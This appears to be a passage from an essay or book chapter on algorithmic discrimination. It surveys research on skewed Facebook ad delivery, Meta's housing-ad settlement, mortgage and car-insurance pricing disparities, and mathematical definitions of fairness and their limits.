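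Suppose an employer bids $10 per click for a job ad with a quality score of 0.05, and the software predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. The ad is then worth 0.25 in an auction for a man (10 × 0.02 + 0.05) and 0.15 in an auction for a woman (10 × 0.01 + 0.05). If the best rival ad is worth 0.20 for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. No women see the ad, even though their predicted click rate is half that of men.

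Other advertisers' bids can also skew an ad's audience. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2019 that an ad for careers in science and engineering reached over 20 percent more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. They suspected that women cost more to reach because other advertisers wanted to reach them too. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at the highest. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach mostly men without knowing it.

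The content of the ad had a much larger effect. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75 percent male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90 percent female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates.

This suggested that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures directly instead of relying on who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures about 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. Among all American users, the audience was still about 60 percent men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45 percent men for the invisible "feminine" ones. Users could not see any difference between the pictures, so the software must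 have been responding to the image data.

Measuring race took more work because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list names, addresses and race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so they could use Facebook's report of where people had seen an ad to roughly estimate how many of each race had seen it. They ran each housing ad a second time after swapping the races between regions, so that local tastes in housing could not explain the result.

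In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for ads for lumber industry jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs. The audiences for housing ads ranged from 51 to more than 72 percent Black, depending on the property.

The researchers placed these ads themselves, so the figures don't describe lumber or taxi ads in general. Ali and colleagues also avoided calling every skew discrimination, since few people object if cosmetics ads go mainly to women. A platform might defend a skewed job ad by saying that fewer women are qualified.

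Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). They advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers were men, and for Instacart, where more were women. On Facebook, the audience for the Domino's ad was more male than the audience for the Instacart ad. LinkedIn showed no such difference. Qualifications could not explain Facebook's result, and LinkedIn's suggests that a platform can sell job ads without reproducing the existing gender split.

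### The housing case against Facebook

The first complaints about Facebook concerned the targeting options it gave advertisers. In 2016 reporters from the investigative news organisation ProPublica bought a housing ad that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". In March 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code.

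Ali and colleagues warned that this would not stop the skew they had measured. They said it might even make the delivery software more important, because advertisers would have to target a broader audience and let the software choose who in it saw the ad. Their experiments contradicted Facebook's argument in another case that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads."

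The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination on 28 March 2019, according to the Justice Department's later settlement agreement (2022). Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that the company's delivery system caused discrimination. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their study less than a week after the charge.

The case became a federal lawsuit in June 2022, by which time Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. The Justice Department alleged that Meta let advertisers select people by protected traits, and that its tool for finding users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers took account of race, religion and sex. It also alleged that the software that delivered the ads relied partly on such traits. The department argued that this was disparate treatment, because Meta intentionally classified users by these traits, and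 that it also had a disparate impact. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

Meta settled the same day and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed. Reuters (2022) reported that it denied wrongdoing. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether skewed delivery breaks the law. Meta also had to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and build a system to reduce the skew, which could cost it far more than the penalty.

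### What the remedy did

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who could have seen a housing ad with the people who did, using this measure:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

The shares are based on impressions, the number of times users see ads. If men and women each account for half of the impressions that eligible users receive from all advertisers, but women receive 60 percent of the impressions for one housing ad, each group's share differs by 10 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of these two differences, or 10 percent, because a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to remove the gap. As the ad runs, the system adjusts Meta's bids for different users to reduce the variance. Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of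 housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and the variance by race to the same limit for 81 percent of them.

Most users tell Meta their sex, but Meta estimates their race from surnames and ZIP codes. It uses this proxy for race to reduce a racial disparity, which supports Dwork and Mulligan's point that finding this kind of bias takes more data. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* points out that if the system succeeds, the result is the same as if the software had received that information. Meta leaves impressions out of the calculation when it doesn't know a user's sex. *Into the Unknown (2026)* addresses how to reduce skew when demographic data is missing.

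Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ads with and without it. Labelling an ad as housing turned the system on, so they took ads for other things, including golf, a hair product and a university, and labelled one copy of each as housing. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. They made 36 comparisons, half by race and half by sex.

The variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the system, and fell below 10 percent in all of them with it, including 15 where it fell below 5 percent. The variance by sex was already under 5 percent in 15 of 18 cases without the system, so there was less to correct.

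The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that had the system on. This is a weakness, because those ads were bound to look closer to their own average. But with the system on, ads as different as golf and hair products reached more similar audiences, which would be unlikely if the system had no effect.

Turning the system on also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by an average of 9.8 percent and raised the price of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

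The settlement allows this, and Imana and colleagues found other weaknesses in its terms. It counts impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives small and large ads equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but the outside reviewer, whom Meta pays, checks only totals that Meta supplies.

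The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. But someone would have to select audiences openly by race and sex, which the settlement stops housing advertisers from doing. The researchers suggest that Meta could do it for the advertisers.

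Meta voluntarily extended its system to job and credit ads, with much less effect. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black. The share was 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 60 to 65 percent with no label. In 2022, a group of women truck drivers complained to the federal employment commission that Meta showed job ads according to sex and age. The complaint was still pending when *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination (2025)* listed it. The Justice Department said court oversight of Meta's housing ads would run until 27 June 2026.

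### Who gets a mortgage

Researchers can test for discrimination in advertising by buying ads, but submitting fake mortgage applications to test lenders would be a crime. American lenders must report most mortgage applications to the government, including each applicant's race, sex and income and whether the lender approved the loan. Researchers use regression on these records to estimate how much more often lenders refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances.

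The answer depends on which financial differences the researchers can adjust for, as it did with the subprime lending figures that Gandy cited. Adjusting for these differences also removes from the estimate the effects of earlier discrimination on borrowers' finances. Regression is therefore better at detecting unequal treatment by the current lender than at measuring Gandy's cumulative disadvantage.

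In 2021 The Markup analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019 and reported that lenders were 80 percent more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants. Lenders objected that the public records leave out credit scores. The economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo had access to confidential records that include credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting software. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), they adjusted for this information and found a much smaller gap in refusal rates, of 1 to 2 percentage points. They thought that risk factors they couldn't see explained part of it.

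The two figures are on different scales. If lenders refuse 5 of every 100 white applicants, 80 percent more is 9 of every 100, a gap of 4 percentage points. The economists' estimate is still lower, and its better data makes it a more believable measure of how lenders treat the applications they receive. The estimate doesn't count people who expected a refusal and never applied.

Access to records also resolved a dispute about the Apple Card. In 2019 a software developer complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator examined records on about 400,000 applicants and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their income can still have very different credit histories. The regulator did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

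Researchers can run a paired test of lending as long as they don't send the applications to a lender. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen, McKay Price and colleagues took real applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked chat models from several companies whether to approve the loan and at what rate. In their main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

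The paired applications differed only in race, so this is strong evidence that race affected the models' advice, though not evidence about any bank's decisions. A lender would also be unlikely to include an applicant's race in the request, though a model might infer it from a name or address.

### Who pays more for one

Two borrowers may both get a mortgage but pay different rates. Those rates are usually hard to compare fairly because lenders can charge risky borrowers more. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues found a way to do so in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022).

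They studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guaranteed against default. The companies charge lenders for the guarantee according to a published grid, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid cost the lender the same to insure. If one pays a higher rate, the difference can't be compensation for default risk, because the lender doesn't bear that risk.

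In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest than others in the same cell on loans to buy a house, and 0.036 points more when they refinanced. On a $250,000 loan, the home-purchase gap comes to about $200 in the first year. The published version estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. It also found similar gaps on these loans at lenders with fully online applications and at other lenders.

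That last result counts against the idea that the gap comes from prejudiced loan officers. The authors suggest that lenders charge more where borrowers have fewer alternatives or are less likely to shop around. A program can find such borrowers without knowing anyone's race. Kroger's vouchers and the hypothetical pharmacy's discount codes are based on the same reasoning, but a mortgage borrower may pay the higher price for thirty years.

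Bhutta and Hizmo challenged this kind of evidence in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021). American borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, to get a lower interest rate. In a sample of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and the two differences offset each other. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but minority borrowers more often chose to pay less upfront, perhaps because they had less cash.

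This is a serious objection to any study that compares only interest rates. Bhutta and Hizmo studied a different part of the market, however, so it doesn't settle the matter for loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If minority families choose higher rates because they have less cash, the lender has treated them equally, but they still pay more each month because they have less wealth.

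### When a better forecast widens the gap

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined what would happen if lenders replaced older statistical models with machine learning. Using records of millions of American mortgages, they built a traditional model and a machine-learning model to predict default without using race. They then estimated the interest rates lenders would charge under each.

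The flexible model predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white and Asian borrowers to benefit. To see how this can happen, suppose the old model gives each of 800 white and 200 Black borrowers a 4 percent risk of default. The flexible model uses a pattern in their data to put half of the 1,000 at 2 percent and half at 6 percent.

| | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
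|---|---|---|
| Number now at 2% | 440 of 800 | 60 of 200 |
| Number now at 6% | 360 of 800 | 140 of 200 |
| Average predicted risk | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The average over all 1,000 borrowers is still 4 percent. The old model's predictions did not show the difference between the groups, and a lender using the new model would charge most of the Black borrowers more.

A flexible model might do this by inferring race from other facts in the file, much as the shop's free-weights discount served as a proxy for sex. Fuster and colleagues compared models with and without race to measure how much of the change came from such inference. They concluded that most of the change arose because the flexible model more closely fitted the relationship between ordinary financial facts and default. Forbidding lenders to use race, or removing its obvious proxies, would therefore leave most of the new gap in place.

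The study simulated a market rather than observing lenders switch models. In the simulation, the new model widened the gap in interest rates, but it also gave slightly more people access to a loan and slightly narrowed the gap in approvals. Whether that makes lending fairer depends on which gap one measures, and computer scientists have since proposed many competing definitions of fairness.

### Car insurance by neighbourhood

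Otis Nash, who lived in a mostly Black neighbourhood on Chicago's West Side, paid Geico $190.69 a month for car insurance. Ryan Hedges, who lived across town in a richer, mostly white area, paid Geico $54.67. ProPublica reported both cases in *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk* (2017), published with Consumer Reports.

To control for differences between customers, the reporters also collected quotes for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old woman with a clean record and excellent credit, at addresses across California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared the quotes with what insurers had paid out per car in each ZIP code. Some insurers charged as much as 30 percent more in minority areas than in white areas with similar payouts. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10 percent more on average in minority areas.

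Insurers replied that they don't collect data on race and that they set prices by risk. They also objected that ProPublica had used average payouts for all insurers, while each company relies on its own customers' claims. California's insurance regulator rejected the analysis too. The objection about averages is reasonable, because one company's customers in a ZIP code may have more accidents than another's, but it is less convincing as an explanation for 33 companies, which can't all have had riskier customers than the area's average.

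Part of the gap could come from how insurers price small areas. A few bad crashes can distort the figures for one ZIP code, so insurers may also use data from the areas around it, as California allowed. Suppose drivers in one ZIP code cost $400 a year each and drivers in the surrounding area cost $600. An insurer that gives the two figures equal weight will price the local drivers as if they cost $500, 25 percent too much. This is Aigner and Cain's formula applied to neighbourhoods. The method can be statistically sound and still overcharge drivers whose neighbours cost more to insure.

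ProPublica's imaginary driver had excellent credit, so the study could not show the effect of credit-based insurance scores, which many American insurers use to predict claims. The Federal Trade Commission had tested these scores in 2007 with data on car insurance policies from five companies. It found that the scores predicted claims, and that using them raised the average predicted risk of Black drivers by 10 percent. To see whether the scores were acting as a proxy for race, it added race to the model. The increase fell to 8.9 percent, so roughly a tenth of the original increase came from the scores acting as a proxy for race.

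The companies had supplied the data voluntarily, and one commissioner dissented partly for that reason. If the figures are right, most of the increase for Black drivers came from a real link between credit and claims, but that link does not explain why someone who misses a card payment should be more likely to crash. The Consumer Federation of America reported in *The One Hundred Percent Penalty* (2023) that safe drivers with poor credit paid about twice as much as those with excellent credit. The report compared prices rather than claims, so it shows how heavily insurers weigh credit, but not whether the weight is justified.

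Driving data could replace some of these proxies with a record of how each person drives, as it did for the drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study who let their insurer monitor them. Other drivers have not been given that choice. Kenn Dahl, a careful driver near Seattle, told the New York Times in 2024 that his premium had risen by 21 percent. The file he requested from the data broker LexisNexis listed 640 trips in his Chevrolet, with every hard brake and sharp acceleration. Such records may still disadvantage some groups, for example if an insurer penalises driving late at night and more Black drivers work night shifts. To test for that, a researcher would need the drivers' race, which insurers say they don't collect, and so would have to estimate it from surnames and ZIP codes, as Meta does.

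## From the discrimination critique to measures of fairness, 2012 to 2026

In the mortgage market that Fuster and colleagues simulated, machine learning narrowed the gap in approvals between groups but widened the gap in interest rates. Whether that is fairer depends on which gap matters more. Computer scientists took up this problem in earnest around 2012 and wrote their answers as formulas that a regulator with the right data could check. Meanwhile, lawyers worked out what discrimination law could do about a program that nobody had designed to discriminate. Their combined work gave regulators measures of fairness, but these cover only part of what Gandy meant by discrimination.

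### Treating similar people similarly

In 2010 the Wall Street Journal reported that Capital One was using a tracking firm called x+1 to help decide which credit cards to show new visitors to its website. The firm used visitors' location, browsing and shopping to assign each of them to one of 66 groups. "White Picket Fences", for example, contained people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The groups came from PRIZM, the system of neighbourhood types that had been Gandy's main commercial example.

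In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues started from this case. They were worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers. They proposed that any two people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should be treated similarly.

The rule needs two measures of distance. One, written d, is how different two people are for the purpose in question, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one. The other, D, is how differently the system treats them. For every pair of people x and y, the system must satisfy:

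D(treatment of x, treatment of y) ≤ d(x, y)

Treatment here means a set of probabilities, because the system decides partly by lottery. If two visitors are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70 percent chance of seeing the better card, the second must have a chance of between 60 and 80 percent. An ordinary scorecard breaks this rule because two applicants one point apart can fall on either side of the cut-off, so that one is certain to get the loan and the other is certain to be refused. The company can choose whichever probabilities earn it the most within the rule, and a computer can find them by a standard method.

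Dwork and colleagues imagined a regulator imposing the measure of similarity between people, or a civil rights organisation proposing it, because they did not trust the company to choose it. They wanted the measure to be public, and they admitted that justifying any particular one was one of the hardest parts of their approach. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who are similar for one decision may not be similar for another, so somebody has to work out who is similar for each decision.

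The scorecard in the earlier example gave a tenant 600 points and an otherwise identical homeowner 620. If credit scores define distance, the lender may treat them somewhat differently. But if the tenant rents because the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure a loan to her grandparents, a civil rights organisation might set the distance at zero. The mathematics works with either number and provides no basis for choosing between them, so it would not settle the disagreement between Gandy and the lender.

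A simpler rule is statistical parity, under which members of each group get the loan, or see the ad, at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues thought it inadequate because a company could obey it in bad faith. A lender could approve half the applicants from each group but pick the most reliable from one and the least reliable from the other. The second group's defaults would then seem to justify refusing its members later.

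However, Dwork and colleagues proved that treating similar people similarly guarantees parity only if the two groups are close on the chosen measure of similarity. If one group has lower credit scores because of past discrimination, and scores define similarity, its members will still get fewer loans. For such cases, Dwork and colleagues proposed "fair affirmative action", which equalises approval rates between the groups while still treating similar people within each group alike.

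### How accurate data produces unequal results

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, explained to lawyers how a company could accidentally put a protected group at a disadvantage. *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016), slides from a talk by Solon Barocas, goes through the same steps. The disadvantage can arise when an analyst decides what to predict. The "ideal customer" could be the person most likely to click on an ad, buy something, stay for years or produce the most profit. This choice can matter more than the accuracy of the prediction.

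The program then learns from past examples. If earlier staff turned people away out of prejudice, and the analyst treats their decisions as correct, the program will learn to do the same. It may also have few examples of people who rarely use banks or the internet. If the company responds by dealing with fewer of them, they lose the chance to show that they are exceptions, and the next set of data will contain even fewer examples of them.

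Better data can correct some of these faults, but it can't remove real inequality. Barocas points out in his slides that as data improves, it reflects the inequality more precisely, until leaving race out of the file makes no difference. This case is hard to address in law. Barocas and Selbst concentrated on American employment law, where an employer can largely meet the business-necessity defence by showing that a program predicts job performance well, even if it does so because it reflects past injustice.

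This reflects an old disagreement about whether discrimination law is meant to stop decision-makers from classifying people by race or sex, or to stop practices that keep some groups below others. The two theories usually lead to the same result when a prejudiced manager refuses to hire Black applicants. They conflict when an accurate program disadvantages Black applicants without using race, because correcting the result may mean taking race into account. In *Discrimination by Database*, a review of an early draft, Grimmelmann (2014) observed that individual acts of discrimination "dissolve into the dataset", which past discrimination already permeates.

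Critics of data mining did not always distinguish between objecting to wrong inferences about people and objecting to the use of accurate ones. Barocas's *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* compares the views of two Federal Trade Commission officials. David Vladeck worried that a health insurer might take someone for an unhealthy eater because they had spent a few hours looking at deep fat fryers online, perhaps to buy a present. Julie Brill's objection would apply even if the person did live on fried food. Collecting more data would help correct the mistake that worried Vladeck, but it would worsen the problem that concerned Brill. Gandy's argument about cumulative disadvantage is closer to Brill's objection, but most of the tests that computer scientists later studied concern errors.

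### Why the common tests conflict

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues the definitions that had accumulated by then, along with the assumptions their inventors often left unstated. Most tests for groups rely on one of these comparisons:

| Test | What must be the same in each group |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | The share of people who get the loan |
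| Equal error rates | The share of good borrowers the lender wrongly flags as risky, and the share of defaulters it misses |
| Calibration | What a score means: of the people given a 30 percent risk, 30 percent default |

When a lender only labels people as risky or safe, the closest equivalent of calibration is that the same share of people labeled risky default in each group.

A hypothetical lender has two groups of 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 10 and 20 percent. In both groups, it flags 60 percent of the people who will default, and half of the people it flags do default.

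| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 60 of 900 | 120 of 800 |
| Share of good borrowers flagged | 6.7% | 15% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 12% | 24% |

The lender can fairly defend its decisions on the grounds that it finds the same share of defaulters in both groups and that flagged applicants are equally likely to default in either. But among applicants who would have repaid, those in the second group are more than twice as likely to be refused a loan, so they also have a fair complaint.

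Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this is a matter of arithmetic. If p is a group's default rate, v the share of flagged people who default, and c the share of defaulters the lender catches, then:

share of good borrowers flagged = p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v × c

If v and c are the same for both groups, the group with more defaults must have a larger share of its good borrowers wrongly flagged. The lender could lower that share to 6.7 percent in the second group by flagging fewer people, but if half of those flagged still default, it would catch only 53 of the 200 defaulters. With better data, it might still catch 120 defaulters while wrongly flagging only 53 good borrowers. A flag would then be a stronger sign of default in the second group, where 69 percent of those flagged would default, than in the first, where 50 percent would.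 The lender could also equalize the shares by wrongly flagging another 75 good borrowers in the first group, but this would help nobody.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The core of it is short. Suppose defaulters have the same average predicted risk, x, in both groups, and good borrowers have the same average, y. If the score is calibrated, the average risk in each group equals the group's default rate, so:

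0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the lender knows exactly who will default. Without perfect foresight, the conditions can hold at once only if the groups default at the same rate.

These proofs arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that criminal courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that made it answered that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. The two sides used different tests of fairness, and because the groups had different rearrest rates, no program that made errors could have passed both.

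The proofs don't establish which test a lender should choose. If the lender dropped calibration, one group would pay for more risk than it poses. Error rates are closer to Gandy's question about who suffers from mistakes, but Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel pointed out that they can differ even when a lender treats everyone with the same risk identically. The lender can still flag more good borrowers in one group because more of that group's members have risks near the cut-off. The gap between 6.7 and 15 percent therefore shows which group is harmed more by the lender's uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that the lender did anything wrong.

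### What a loan does to the next application

A lender could pass any of these tests without knowing whether its loans had left anyone better off. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues studied that question in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, defaulting on a loan lowers a borrower's credit score by more than repaying it raises the score.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes off 150. A loan then raises the person's expected score if the probability of repayment is more than two-thirds. A lender that earns $100 on a good loan and loses $400 on a bad one needs a probability of at least four-fifths to break even. It will therefore refuse people whose probability falls between two-thirds and four-fifths, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

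Now take a group of 300 people, of whom 100 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 100 have a 75 percent chance and 100 have a 50 percent chance.

| Who gets a loan | Average change in the group's scores |
|---|---|
| Only those with a 90% chance | +17.5 |
| Those with a 90% or 75% chance | +23.8 |
| Everyone | +11.3 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender stops at the first row. A rule that moves the lender to the second row helps the poorer group. But if the lender approves nearly everyone in a richer group, a rule requiring equal selection rates pushes the lender towards the third row, and the poorer group ends up with lower scores than it would have had without the rule. If more of its members were in the riskiest category, its average score would fall below its starting level.

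Liu and colleagues proved that a rule requiring equal selection rates can produce any of these results, as can a rule requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay. They also found that such rules are more likely to help if the lender's scores underrate the poorer group, because the extra borrowers are then safer than their scores indicate. Scores may well underrate people with short credit histories in this way.

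This is the closest the mathematics comes to Gandy's cumulative disadvantage, and it counts against simply demanding equal rates. But the model covers only one decision per person, and people who are refused a loan keep the same score. Gandy argues that a refusal can itself make later missed payments more likely. If that happened often, the case for approving more people would be stronger than the table suggests.

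### One system at a time

Dwork and colleagues called their own work "decidedly 'local'" and quoted the economist H. Peyton Young's remark that no invisible hand turns just decisions in separate places into a just result overall. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), which Dwork co-wrote, returns to this problem by studying decisions that follow one another. In its example, a company hires a team and later promotes the best member. It could give two equally able applicants the same chance of a job, then put one among brilliant colleagues and the other among weak ones. Each step can look fair by itself even though the two applicants have very different chances of promotion.

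One company controls both of those steps, so a regulator would at least know whom to question. In the earlier example, five different organisations control the five gates from school to mortgage, and none of them would be responsible for the gap at the end.

A test of a single system also doesn't measure who has to face that system. A lender could buy a list of poor households, advertise expensive loans only to them, and still pass every test in the table above by treating the Black and white households on the list alike. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example from hiring. Employers use automated video interviews mostly for shop and call-centre jobs, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. The burden falls on people with low pay even if the software scores men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally well.

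Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019) discusses the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's finding that American courts had rejected discrimination claims by Black women after comparing them with Black men or with white women. A lender with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men applying could approve 80 percent of white women and Black men but only 60 percent of Black women and white men. Its approval rate would still be 70 percent for each sex and each race. Meta's housing settlement, which sets separate limits for sex and race, would allow the same pattern.

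Programmers can fix this by testing smaller groups, as long as each has enough people in it. Hoffmann's wider complaint is harder to address. Discrimination law developed around finding a culprit, and she argues that researchers have replaced the bad actor with the bad dataset or the bad algorithm. In her view, they treat whatever they can't trace to a particular fault in the system as somebody else's problem or a regrettable fact of history.

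### Groups that no law protects

Group tests also need a list of groups, which usually comes from a statute. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, argued in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that these statutes do not cover most of the groups that algorithms create. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others consist of people who scroll at a certain speed or use a certain browser. A lender can generally charge any of these groups more without breaking discrimination law, unless the group overlaps heavily with a protected one.

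One traditional reason for protecting race or sex is that people can't change them. Wachter argues that an algorithmic group can be just as hard to leave, because its members don't know that it exists, what puts people in it or when the criteria change. She calls this "artificial immutability". She would have the law examine the criteria, including whether they are stable, open to inspection and supported by evidence, rather than add groups such as dog owners to the statute.

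Her theory explains what was wrong with Hazem Salem's position before he saw his Kroger file. Once he knew about the "non-loyal" label, it was no longer immutable, because he could buy all his groceries at Fred Meyer. Disclosure would help Tavani's executive less than it helped Salem. Even if the lender told him that he resembled people who start businesses and go bankrupt, he couldn't stop resembling them.

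The main difficulty is deciding which predictions the protection should cover. Almost any prediction creates groups, and a shop should not have to defend in court which customers it sends vouchers to. Limiting the protection to credit, housing, insurance and work would confine it to decisions that can change someone's life, but it would exclude most of the marketing segments that first interested Gandy.

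Dwork's similarity rule protects even groups that have no name, because it compares individuals. If two applicants are equally creditworthy, a lender must not make them very different offers because one scrolls faster. Group tests are easier to use because they don't require agreement on a measure of similarity, but they don't protect unnamed groups.

### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in a 2026 book chapter that the movement for algorithmic fairness has done little to prevent harm from automated decisions. He spent years helping to build the field and wrote its standard textbook with Barocas and Moritz Hardt. He describes the work as "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

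One reason is that its question is too narrow. If COMPAS had made the same errors for Black and white defendants, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit. Hiring software has the same problem. Journalists found that a video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when they added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. A bookshelf has no bearing on how well someone will do a job. The companies that sell such tools advertise that they have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether its predictions are any good.

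*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook, makes the related point that a company can often equalise its results between groups easily. Doing so may help it avoid the question of whether it should be making such decisions at all. Gandy expressed this worry more bluntly when he remarked that the panoptic sort cannot be transformed.

Narayanan also charges that researchers treated a political disagreement as a technical one. Narayanan's example is Amazon's free same-day delivery, which reporters found in 2016 reached white residents at more than twice the rate for Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the delivery areas by cost and efficiency, much as Kozmo had defended its delivery map years before. Somebody has to decide how much of its own money a shop should spend to offset a history of segregation. Researchers can supply a formula to match any answer,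 but Narayanan thinks voters should choose the answer, and American voters have mostly been unenthusiastic about redistribution.

He wants researchers to study whole organisations, including their staff, their appeals procedures and the people they judge. An agency with a fixed budget might help more people by enlarging a programme than by paying for a better prediction of who needs it most. Being able to challenge a decision may help a person more than a lower average error rate would. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after officials, relying partly on an automated system, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud and gave them no proper chance to appeal.

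Defenders of measurement can point to successes that Narayanan himself lists. Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applications after finding that it was biased against women. Police in Durham, England, changed a risk-assessment tool because it might single out people from poor areas. Meta's system for housing ads reduced the racial skew in their audiences. Each case involved a difference that somebody could measure. Narayanan rightly gives much of the credit to public scrutiny and legal pressure, but the reporters and lawyers needed those measurements.

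Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, add that human decisions are often so ambiguous that a court can't tell whether anyone discriminated. A loan officer may not know why he refused an application, and nobody can rerun his judgement with the applicant's race changed. An investigator with access to a program can run that test thousands of times. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, argues for writing goals down as formulas, since people then have to state what they value. For example, a bank that has to choose between equal error rates and calibration would have to acknowledge the choice.

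These replies are a better answer to the charge that measuring was a mistake than to the charge that researchers measured too little. Researchers could record which jobs require automated interviews, how much the applicants earn and how often each applicant has faced such a test. The published definitions leave this out because each covers only one system, and studying it would require records from many employers. Gandy's claim about lenders, insurers and landlords is hard to test for the same reason, but on a larger scale.

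### How much of this came from Gandy

Gandy's influence is clearest in the work of Barocas, who trained in Gandy's own discipline, media and communication. In *Hazarding A Guess*, a presentation to the OECD, Barocas (2012) cited Gandy's books on unequal opportunity and historical disparities. On the next slide, he called for a move from fair procedures towards distributive justice, and cited Dwork and colleagues on how difficult it is to define fairness exactly. His 2016 slides opened with the title of Gandy's essay "It's Discrimination, Stupid".

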